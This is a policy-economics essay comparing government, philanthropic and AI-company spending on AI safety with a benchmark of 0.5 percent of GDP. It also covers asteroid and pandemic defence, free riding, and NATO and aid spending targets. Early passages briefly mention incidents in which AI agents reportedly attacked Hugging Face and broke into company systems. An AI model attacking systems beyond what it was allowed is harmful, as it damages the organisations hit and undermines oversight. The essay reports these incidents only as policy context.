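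These add up to £415 million. If Britain spent it all in one year, it would be 0.013 percent of GDP, about one thirty-eighth of the benchmark. The Treasury doesn't say how long the institute's £120 million has to last. Spread over four years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by half, to £90 million. The £130 million for cyber defence would be useful even if AI posed no threat to humanity's survival, since ordinary criminals already attack hospitals and power companies.

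In the United States, the incidents had not raised CAISI's budget by November. A House committee had already approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year for it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because, Roll Call reports, he accepted that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, he repeated that the right amount was probably close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources but named no sum. Even $100 million would be less than a thousandth of the benchmark.

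An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* outlines a bill that would give NIST as a whole $1.1 billion. The bill is still a proposal, and the government is running on temporary funding until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

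The White House responded with a voluntary agreement with AI companies and a task force, which has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, wants incidents reported promptly and says developers must help repair the systems their products break into, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Companies would pay most of the cost of this work, which would count as mitigation spending if it lowered extinction risk but would hardly appear in the federal budget.

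### Pandemics and asteroids

Governments spend more on pandemic defence than on AI safety, but mostly to prevent ordinary outbreaks. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for measures such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. That is $17.6 billion a year, or about 0.05 percent of current GDP. Shulman and Thornley use this request in costing their package. A strict count of spending to prevent extinction includes only what a country buys because of that threat. A broad count would include all of the $17.6 billion, but a strict one would leave out nearly all of it, since preventing another Covid-19 is enough to justify such measures.

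A system built to detect unfamiliar or engineered pathogens counts more clearly as spending to prevent extinction. The Nucleic Acid Observatory would cost $18.4 billion to set up across the United States and $10.4 billion a year to run. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention requested $45 million for its Biothreat Radar programme in fiscal year 2027, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. The two systems differ in purpose and scale, but the request is less than half a percent of the observatory's annual running cost.

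Spending on asteroid defence is easier to divide because scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of a strike that could end civilisation at about 1 in 700,000, and of one that causes mass deaths locally at about 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so its yearly chance of a direct hit from one of these smaller asteroids is about 1 in a million. The two risks total about 2.4 in a million a year, and the larger asteroids account for nearly 60 percent of that. If spending were divided in proportion to risk, about $175 million of the $300 million the country spent on asteroid defence in 2025 would go towards preventing the end of civilisation.

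Much of the work concerns objects too small to end civilisation. A 2005 law required NASA to find at least 90 percent of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but Congress provided little money at first. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation would be much harder to move.

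The United States spends about thirty times as much on asteroids as on CAISI. Yet the superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 0.03 percent, which averages about 1 in 90,000 a year, more than seven times the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid. The larger asteroid budget may still be justified, because engineers know roughly how to deflect an asteroid spotted years in advance, while nobody has a comparably clear method for making powerful AI safe.

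### What asteroid spending implies about the value of a life

Chevalier's figure of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million, rests on rough inputs. She estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and rounds the total cost up generously to $3 billion. Her guess is that this work has permanently halved the risk. Over the ten years in Jones's model, the expected number of American lives saved is

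2.4 in a million × 10 years × ½ × 340 million people ≈ 4,100

Dividing $3 billion by that number gives her figure. At Jones's value, the same reduction in risk would be worth about $31 billion, or $3 billion a year.

The table shows how the implied value of a life changes with her assumptions. The calculations are simple variations on hers and do not appear in her comment.

| Assumption | Implied value of an American life |
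|---|---|
| Her original assumptions | $0.7 million |
| Cost of $2.3 billion instead of $3 billion | $0.6 million |
| Benefits last 30 years, with no extra upkeep | $0.2 million |
| A city-killer kills 1 million Americans instead of all of them | $1.2 million |
| The work removed a tenth of the risk instead of half | $3.7 million |
| Both of the last two changes | $6.2 million |

The fourth row corrects an apparent error in her calculation, which treats a city-killer asteroid that hits the United States as though it would kill the whole population. The correction raises the implied value, but only to about a sixth of Jones's figure. Her guess that the work halved the risk matters more. If NASA has removed only a tenth of the risk, which is possible given that it has moved only one small asteroid, actual spending is not far from the level that the official value of a life would justify.

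She also assumes constant returns, meaning that every dollar saved the same number of lives. If the first telescopes and the first test mission achieved most of the benefit, another dollar might save only a tenth as many lives as the average, and the present budget would be about right at $7.5 million a life. Chevalier accepts that weaker returns would raise her figure, but thinks spending is probably still low by the usual standards. That seems more likely, but her inputs are rough enough that errors in them could produce a tenfold gap.

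Europe seems to underspend by about the same proportion as the United States. She puts European Union spending at $193 million a year, a generous estimate that is about half the American level per person. Studies also put the value of a statistical life in Europe at about half the American value. Other countries spend almost nothing, though they face the same danger.

The asteroid case also shows that one percentage would not suit every threat. By her method, removing the entire risk would save about 8,200 American lives over a decade, worth about $61 billion at Jones's value per life. That is less than 0.02 percent of GDP a year, so even perfect protection against asteroids could not justify a budget near 0.5 percent.

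### Why each country spends less than all would want

Preventing extinction protects everyone, whether or not they pay for it. A country that weighs the cost of a safety programme against only the benefit to its own people will therefore reject some programmes that are worthwhile for the world.

Suppose two equal countries, A and B, can buy any of five safety measures, ranked from most to least useful. Each measure costs $10 billion and protects both countries equally.

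| Measure | Benefit to A | Benefit to B | Joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $30 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| Second | $16 billion | $16 billion | $32 billion |
| Third | $8 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion |
| Fourth | $6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Fifth | $4 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion |

Acting alone, country A buys the first two measures and stops, because the third costs $10 billion and brings A only $8 billion in benefits. B would make the same choice. Together they would buy four, because only the fifth costs more than its benefit to both countries combined. The best total spending is $20 billion for either country alone and $40 billion for the two together.

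If A and B split the cost of all four measures equally, each pays $20 billion for $60 billion in benefits and comes out $40 billion ahead. But if B will buy the first two measures anyway, A can pay nothing and come out $46 billion ahead. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other. They may end up with only two measures, or with none for as long as each expects the other to act first.

In the notation of Jones's model, if X is total spending and V is what survival is worth to a country in dollars, a country acting alone stops when

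−δ′(X) × V = 1

while the two together stop when

−δ′(X) × (V of A + V of B) = 1

The second condition allows each dollar to remove half as much risk before spending stops, so total spending is higher.

A country that free rides misses a chance to reduce risk, but it doesn't undo the safety that others have paid for. Other countries can, however, undo the benefit of restrictions on AI development. Chevalier warns that if the United States limits its own AI industry, other countries may increase the risk to win the business it gives up, especially poorer countries, which gain more from extra income. Suppose country A gives up $20 billion of output by slowing down, and country B speeds up enough to return the risk to its original level. A's lost output still counts as mitigation spending, so A's spending rises as a share of GDP even though nobody is safer.

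### How much free riding explains

Jones's central case assumes that everyone pays and that spending a year of world GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it paid alone, each percentage point of its GDP would buy about a quarter as much safety. In the paper's units, an American's first dollar would then buy $1.08 of safety instead of $4.23, and the best American share would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to about 2 percent. In consistent units, the best share at a 1 percent risk is zero even with full cooperation. American spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent if everyone pays, and about 9 percent if the United States pays alone.

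The result is different if the elasticity of risk is constant, so that the first dollars reduce risk the most. The best total budget is then roughly proportional to the value at stake. Suppose that all countries together would choose to spend 0.5 percent of world GDP, or $640 billion. If people value their lives in proportion to their income, the United States has about a quarter of the value at stake. Acting alone, it would choose a total budget of about $163 billion, which is 0.5 percent of its own GDP. Other countries would add nothing, because that total is already more than any of them would choose alone. Free riding would cut the world's budget by about three-quarters but leave American spending roughly unchanged.

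Free-riding does not appear to explain the $10 million under either calculation. The United States would still spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars alone under assumptions that favour a large joint budget, and if the assumptions favour no spending, it would spend nothing whether or not others cooperated.

Free riding also predicts the wrong pattern of AI safety spending across countries. Britain produces about 3 percent of world output and has the most to gain from letting the United States pay, yet it spends about sixty times as large a share of its GDP on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. Asteroid defence fits the theory better, because the largest economy pays the most and most others pay nothing. Free riding is therefore a good explanation for why some countries spend nothing on a shared danger, but not for why the United States spends so little on AI safety.

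### What voters and officials can judge

Another of Chevalier's explanations is that the public wants protection but can't tell how much is enough. She cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it. Despite this support, the budget for asteroid defence is less than a dollar per person a year.

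Voters have better evidence about the risk from asteroids than about the risk from AI. In early 2025, astronomers estimated a 3 percent chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, then ruled out a collision as they learned more about its path. No observation could settle whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.03 percent or 10 percent. A politician who spends too little on reducing this risk is unlikely to lose an election over it, because voters can't tell beforehand that the spending is too low, and none would be alive after an extinction.

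Incidents can partly make up for this by giving voters something to see, and the British package suggests that they can influence spending. But the money tends to go towards whatever has just gone wrong. An attack on a company's computers is a clear reason to improve cyber defence, but it is much weaker evidence of how many researchers a country needs to prevent extinction.

Officials also face practical limits on staffing. Kratsios told Congress that people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector, and Obernolte's bill caps how many technical experts CAISI may hire. At $500,000 a post, $10 million pays for only 20 people. The Associated Press reports that the office hired and fired one director within days in April, lost the next after a few months, and still has no permanent leader. Such an agency might struggle to use a sudden budget increase well, although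 a larger and more secure budget would also make recruiting easier.

Science spending in general is also under pressure. The administration's 2027 request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million while raising CAISI's budget. In that context, $28 million is a sign that CAISI is a priority, though it is tiny next to any estimate of what reducing extinction risk is worth.

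### What American lives alone would justify

A country should buy protection whose benefits to its own citizens exceed the cost, even if other countries free ride on it. The $400 billion package from Shulman and Thornley passes their cost-benefit test when only American lives are counted, so the United States could fund it without a treaty.

Cooperation can make more expensive measures worthwhile. In another of their examples, a programme costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by the same 0.1 percentage points. That is more than the programme is worth to Americans alone, but a coalition could share the cost. If the value of lives is proportional to GDP, the United States and the European Union together would gain about $1.09 trillion, slightly more than the programme costs. They could, for example, divide the cost in proportion to GDP.

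A government can also give weight to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley note that the Biden administration included harm to other countries in its social cost of carbon, the figure US agencies used for the damage from each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. Applying the same rule to extinction would bring a country's own best budget closer to the joint one, but its taxpayers would be paying for benefits that go mostly to foreigners.

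Present budgets are so small that increasing them can be justified without any of this. Ten years of CAISI at $10 million a year costs $100 million. At $7.5 million a life, that is worth spending if it saves 13 American lives in expectation, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 25 million. At Obernolte's $100 million a year, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 2.5 million. Even if the superforecasters are right that the risk over the coming decade is only 0.01 percent, CAISI would need to eliminate only about 1/250 of that risk to justify the larger budget.

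That standard is low, but an agency doesn't meet it just by testing models. Somebody has to act on the results, and the Associated Press reports that the office has stopped publishing its research.

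## What philanthropies and AI companies spend

Private donors gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly six times the combined budgets of the American and British testing institutes. The total for 2026 could reach $1.85 billion. Both figures are sums of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that Manifund, a platform for public grants, updates regularly. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses from public information. Some money is counted twice, for example when a large foundation funds a smaller grantmaker on the same list.

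| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
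| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mixed |

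Most of the figures in the 2026 column are planned spending, and some of the plans cover more than AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million, for instance, is also for its work on animal welfare and democracy.

### How much donors have paid

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied over 70 percent of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund put its contribution at $409 million by adding two public lists of grants, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. That compares with $168 million in 2024, and the foundation forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026.

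These are commitments, which can take years to turn into payments. Coefficient recently committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. If it pays both in equal annual instalments, it will pay about $58 million of the $138 million in the first year. The public lists are also incomplete. By mid-October they showed about $287 million of grants for 2026, although the foundation says it committed $352 million in August alone. They omitted its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution.

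Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, so AI safety would be about half. The rest includes animal welfare and global health, and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes one especially large commitment to programmes that save and improve lives. Coefficient counts biosecurity separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026, which would add to the mitigation total if pathogen defence is included. Some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from them.

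The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up to distribute his donations, recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies the recipients based on their websites and assigns 86 percent of the money, about $29.5 million, to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. In 2026 the fund recommended $63.1 million in its main round, with Moskovitz paying $29.0 million of it. The amounts paid can differ from the amounts recommended. The fund withdrew one recommendation in October over the recipient's public statements, and it has revised the 2026 total down since announcing it.

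Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. In 2025 it directed more than $75 million to all causes, including more than $60 million to AI safety. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast $350 million from Longview in 2026 by doubling the first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website. The current edition uses a different method and forecasts $200 million, which lowers the field's expected total by 8 percent.

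Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in February 2025. It ran three more calls for proposals in 2026 but had named no winners by 1 November. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, is not included in Manifund's main table. Its eight grants for 2025 total $7.1 million, including $1 million for the media company HITRECORD. It has paused its fellowships for doctoral students.

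### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest gap between promises and payments is at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the Foundation expects to invest $25 billion in "AI resilience" and curing disease in the years ahead. By late September 2026, the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report that Manifund cites.

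It is unclear how much of this is for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year, but that also covers health, jobs and community programmes. In June, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but it had published no list of them by November. Resilience covers pandemic defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. An even split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million.

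In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). These earlier grants were not for AI safety, so Manifund reasonably puts the Foundation's AI safety giving for 2025 at zero.

### What Anthropic's listing could add

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' donations at up to three to one.

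All of this rises and falls with the share price, as Canelakes points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The founders' pledge alone has more than tripled in value within the year.

| Date in 2026 | Price used | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion company valuation | About $38 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | About $79 billion |
| November | Offer price of $83 | $112 billion |
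| 19 November | First day's close of $97.17 | About $131 billion |

The February value assumes that each founder held 1.8 percent of the company, a Forbes estimate cited in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. For October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, puts the founders' shares at about $99 billion. The last value scales the $112 billion by the closing price in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Even the $112 billion is uncertain, since Reuters, cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), values the founders' stakes at nearly $150 billion, 80 percent of which is close to $120 billion.

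The money may arrive slowly or go to other causes. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. If the founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a quarter of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $2.8 billion a year. That is more than all its donors together expect to give in 2026, but less than 0.01 percent of US GDP.

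These donations might also fund work that could reduce their own value. If governments or companies slowed AI development to make it safer, Anthropic's shares would probably fall, shrinking the safety budget. Some funders also worry about independence. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies but by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

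### Could donors reach 0.5 percent?

The $163 billion benchmark is 88 times the giving that Manifund's list implies for 2026 and 290 times the 2025 total. If giving doubled every year from its expected 2026 level, it would reach the benchmark in between six and seven years.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the leading AI companies could create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that giving away 10 percent a year would come to roughly $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Even if all of it went to AI safety, it would be about 0.12 percent of US GDP. To meet the 0.5 percent benchmark at the same rate, donors would need $1.63 trillion in assets, more than Anthropic was worth at its offer price.

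Donors would also struggle to hand out so much money. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 full-time staff handle Coefficient's AI work, or about $13 million each for a $1 billion programme. At that rate, distributing $163 billion would take about 12,000 people.

A donor who cares equally about people everywhere also has reason to stop funding extinction prevention much sooner than a government. In a comment on Impatient_Longtermist's post, Midtermist12 points out that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, while US agencies would pay $10 million to save one. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points saves about 800,000 lives in expectation across a world of 8 billion people. Charities could save the same number for $4 billion, if they could keep saving lives at that price, but the same cut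 in risk is worth up to $340 billion to the United States alone.

AI safety is an excellent use of a donor's money at $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 points, the range that Linch gave. At $40 billion, the figure implied for Shulman and Thornley's package, the malaria charities are a better use unless the donor gives weight to future generations. Philanthropy is therefore suited to finding the cheap measures first, but by this reasoning donors would leave most of a 0.5 percent programme to governments. Consistent with that, Impatient_Longtermist, the post's author, replies that Jones was writing for policymakers who already use the official value of a life.

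### What AI companies disclose

AI companies might spend more on safety than all the donors combined, but they publish too little for anyone to be sure. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, writes that they invest "substantial resources" in the safety of their models but gives no amount.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never delivered the promised amount. Outsiders could not calculate that amount because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured.

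Anthropic instead gave a headcount, saying in August 2026 that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. If each post costs $500,000 a year, that is $75 million a year, more than seven times the budget of the US testing office. But only part of the security work, such as stopping thieves from copying a powerful model, is clearly connected to extinction risk. Reliability work keeps the service running for paying customers, and privacy work protects their data.

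Anthropic's accounts show the scale of its spending but give no total for safety. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, one percent of this spending is about $180 million a year, so the safety total depends more on whether safety research uses 2 percent or 10 percent of it than on the pay of 150 engineers.

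The cost of delays is even harder to find in the accounts. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year, so a delay that lost it a tenth of one month's revenue would cost $270 million, but the accounts would show no expense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, which limits how much output investors should expect Anthropic to give up.

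The amounts that companies give to outside researchers are easier to find, and small:

- Nvidia has committed computing that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, has committed $5 million.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of "$10 million+" in 2023 and has distributed most of it.
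- Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a British fund for alignment research worth over £27 million, but the amount from each is not public.

Spread over the years they cover, these come to well under $100 million a year.

### Why nobody can add up company spending

US accounting rules require companies to report what they spend on research and development, but the rules have no category for safety. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on alignment research, $300 million on testing for dangerous abilities, $600 million on security, and $1 billion on training its model to follow instructions reliably. It could truthfully report a safety budget of $100 million, $400 million, $1 billion or $2 billion, depending on which of these it counted. Customers would pay for the largest item anyway. Even if companies shared a list of categories, an auditor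 who wanted to exclude work that pays for itself would need to know what an identical company that cared only about profit would spend.

Companies' spending on safety can still be estimated very roughly. A low estimate is $300 million a year, which assumes that half of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's 2025 count work at companies and cost $1 million each, including computing. A high estimate is about $9 billion, which assumes that five developers each spend as much on computing as Anthropic and devote a tenth of it to safety, broadly defined. The high estimate is thirty times the low one, and both rest on assumptions that companies could replace with actual figures.

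### The gap, and the factor of 1,000

The table below compares all three kinds of spending with GDP in 2026. The totals are worldwide, so comparing them with US GDP makes the gap look smaller than it is for any single country. The low end of the government range is roughly the combined budgets of the American and British institutes, and the high end adds a generous allowance for other governments. The range excludes general pandemic defence.

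| Source | Yearly total | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP | Multiple to reach 0.5% of US GDP | Multiple to reach 0.5% of world GDP | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $0.57 billion | 0.0017% | 0.0004% | 290 | 1,100 | Double counting and unpublished grants |
| Philanthropy, 2026 | $0.37–1.85 billion | 0.001–0.006% | 0.0003–0.0014% | 88–440 | 350–1,700 | Published grants at the low end, plans at the high end |
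| Companies | $0.3–9 billion | 0.001–0.03% | 0.0002–0.007% | 18–540 | 71–2,100 | What counts as safety |
| Governments | $0.1–1 billion | 0.0003–0.003% | 0.0001–0.0008% | 160–1,600 | 640–6,400 | Programmes outside the main institutes |
| All three, 2026 | $0.8–12 billion | 0.002–0.04% | 0.0006–0.009% | 14–210 | 54–830 | Company spending |

Impatient_Longtermist claims that AI safety is underfunded by a factor of more than 1,000, comparing Jones's 1 percent of US GDP, or $290 billion, with world spending of "just over $100m" in 2024. That spending figure is too low, since Coefficient alone committed $168 million that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $41 million, slightly under $30 million from Longview and a few million from a smaller fund bring the total to about $240 million. The corrected factor is about 1,200, so the claim is true for 2024 if only philanthropy counts and the target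 is 1 percent of GDP. With a target of 0.5 percent, the factor is about 600.

Donors have since closed much of that gap. Giving would need to rise 176-fold from the level they plan for 2026 to reach 1 percent of US GDP. If company and government spending is included at the top of its estimated ranges, the total would need to rise about 28-fold.

The claim still holds on some other definitions. The US testing office's $10 million budget is about one 16,000th of the benchmark. Even if we add its parent agency's other work on AI and the National Science Foundation's $20 million in safety grants, the benchmark is still about 2,200 times the total. In 2025, 0.5 percent of world GDP was 1,100 times what philanthropies spent. The average best share in Jones's simulations, 8.1 percent of GDP, is about 1,400 times what donors plan to give in 2026.

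A target many times larger than spending shows underfunding only if the target is right. In consistent units, Jones's optimal share of GDP is zero at a 1 percent risk of extinction, so AI safety would have no shortfall. At a 5 percent risk, it amounts to nearly 1,500 times what the donors plan to spend in 2026.

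## How GDP-share targets have worked, and what could replace them

Governments have committed to spending a share of national income on defence, foreign aid and research. None of those shares was set by calculating the point at which another dollar stops being worth spending, and neither was 0.5 percent, which Jones chose only to draw a chart. But ministers have had to report against the older targets for years, so there is a record of how such targets have affected budgets.

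| Target | Earlier level | Latest level | Who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2% of GDP on defence (2014) | 1.4% in 2014 (Europe and Canada) | 2.3% in 2025 | 28 of 31 members with armed forces |
| United Nations, 0.7% of national income on aid (1970) | 0.54% in 1961 | About 0.33% in 2024 | Four countries |
| European Union, 3% of GDP on research (2002) | About 1.8% in 2002 | About 2.2% in 2023 | Four countries |

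### NATO's 2 percent and its successor

NATO's defence ministers first agreed on 2 percent in 2006, according to NATO (2026). Heads of government adopted the figure again at a summit in Wales in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and gave themselves a decade to reach it. Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes the pledge as a response to structural underfunding. Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025) note in *Setting targets* that the allies agreed only to "aim to move towards" higher spending, and that nobody could penalise a country that fell short.

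For years the pledge looked like a failure. Three members met the target in 2014 and only seven in 2022, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). But after inflation, European members and Canada spent 33 percent more in 2022 than in 2014, an increase of about 3.6 percent a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, their spending rose another 54 percent in three years, or about 15 percent a year, so fear of Russia plainly raised spending more than the target did.

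The spending target may still have helped. Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, compares two NATO members, Denmark and Norway, with Finland and Sweden, which faced the same threat from Russia but had not yet joined. He concludes that the pledge raised spending, especially on equipment, because NATO lets allies influence one another's plans in public and in private. Four countries are a small sample, but the comparison separates the effect of the pledge from that of the threat. The allies had also promised to spend 20 percent of their defence budgets on major equipment, and CSIS finds that the average share rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 32 percent in 2025. This equipment target seems to have mattered as well as the target for total spending.

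Countries near NATO's 2 percent target found cheaper ways to meet it. Baird Maritime reports that Italy spent 1.5 percent of GDP on defence in 2024 and reached 2 percent the next year through accounting changes, such as counting soldiers' pensions and the coastguard. NATO's definition does include military pensions, as well as coastguards to the extent that they are trained, equipped and deployed like soldiers. For 2025, ten countries filed figures between 2.00 and 2.05 percent, according to DW. NATO could therefore announce in its annual report that every ally had reported at least 2 percent.

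That lasted a few months, until NATO officials asked three of the ten countries to review their numbers. The revised figures in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) are 1.86 percent for Czechia, 1.57 for Slovenia and 1.48 for Albania. Czechia had reported 2.01 percent, its prime minister said in Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026). The embarrassment had some effect, as the Czech government promised in *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit* (2026) to spend 36 billion koruna more on defence next year to reach 2 percent.

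By then the allies had a larger target. In 2025 they agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related items such as infrastructure, cyber defence and civil preparedness. Spain obtained an exemption. Members must submit yearly plans and will review the commitment in 2029. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five members will meet the 3.5 percent part this year and 17 will meet the 1.5 percent part, which is defined much more loosely.

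Italy again shows why the loosely defined part of the target is easier to meet. Its government considered counting a bridge to Sicily as NATO spending, which would cost about 0.2 percent of GDP a year at the peak of construction. The investment bank Equita called this "opportunistic accounting", according to Defense News' *In Italy, a bridge to Sicily may offer piece to NATO spending* (2025). After American criticism, Italy said it had earmarked no defence funds for the bridge (Kington, *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending*, 2025). This year Italy plans to raise its combined total by 0.71 percent of GDP, but most of the increase will come from domestic security such as policing, according to Reuters' *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026).

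Core spending will be harder to fake. European members and Canada should reach 2.53 percent this year, and Janes forecasts that members other than the United States will average only about 2.5 percent in 2030. An economist at Allianz Trade told Reuters that the 5 percent target "can change any time", which makes arms makers reluctant to build new factories. Safety researchers deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate would have the same doubt about a 0.5 percent target.

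### The aid target and its arithmetic

The aid target began in 1958, when the World Council of Churches proposed that rich countries send at least 1 percent of their national income to poor ones, roughly double the flow at the time. In *Ghost of 0.7%*, a history of the target, Clemens and Moss (2005) found no record of how the Council arrived at the figure. Economists working separately estimated that developing countries needed foreign capital on the order of $10 billion a year, which happened to be about 1 percent of rich-country income in 1961.

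That 1 percent included private investment. Governments can't control or predict private flows, as OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* points out, so officials looked for a separate target for aid. A commission led by Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, chose between 0.70 and 0.75 percent. One of its staff recalled that 0.6 percent would have seemed too modest, because France already gave more, and that the commission settled on 0.70 as "simple, attainable and adequate". In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to make their "best efforts" to reach it.

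The economists' method was at least explicit. It assumed that growth depends on investment, and that foreign money must cover whatever poor countries cannot save themselves:

capital needed, as a share of rich-country GDP = Y_poor × (k × g − s) / Y_rich

The two Ys are the total GDPs of poor and rich countries, k is the capital needed to produce a dollar of yearly output, g is the growth target, and s is the savings rate in poor countries. Clemens and Moss set k at 3.5 and g at 6 percent, close to the values used in the 1960s, and ran the calculation for two years.

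| The poorest countries | 1963 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment needed, share of their GDP | 21% | 21% |
| Their own savings, share of their GDP | 13.1% | 20.3% |
| Their combined GDP | $98 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Rich countries' combined GDP | $1.2 trillion | $28.4 trillion |
| Foreign capital needed, share of rich-country GDP | 0.64% | 0.03% |
| Part of that supplied as aid | 75% | 36% |
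| Aid needed, share of rich-country GDP | 0.48% | 0.01% |

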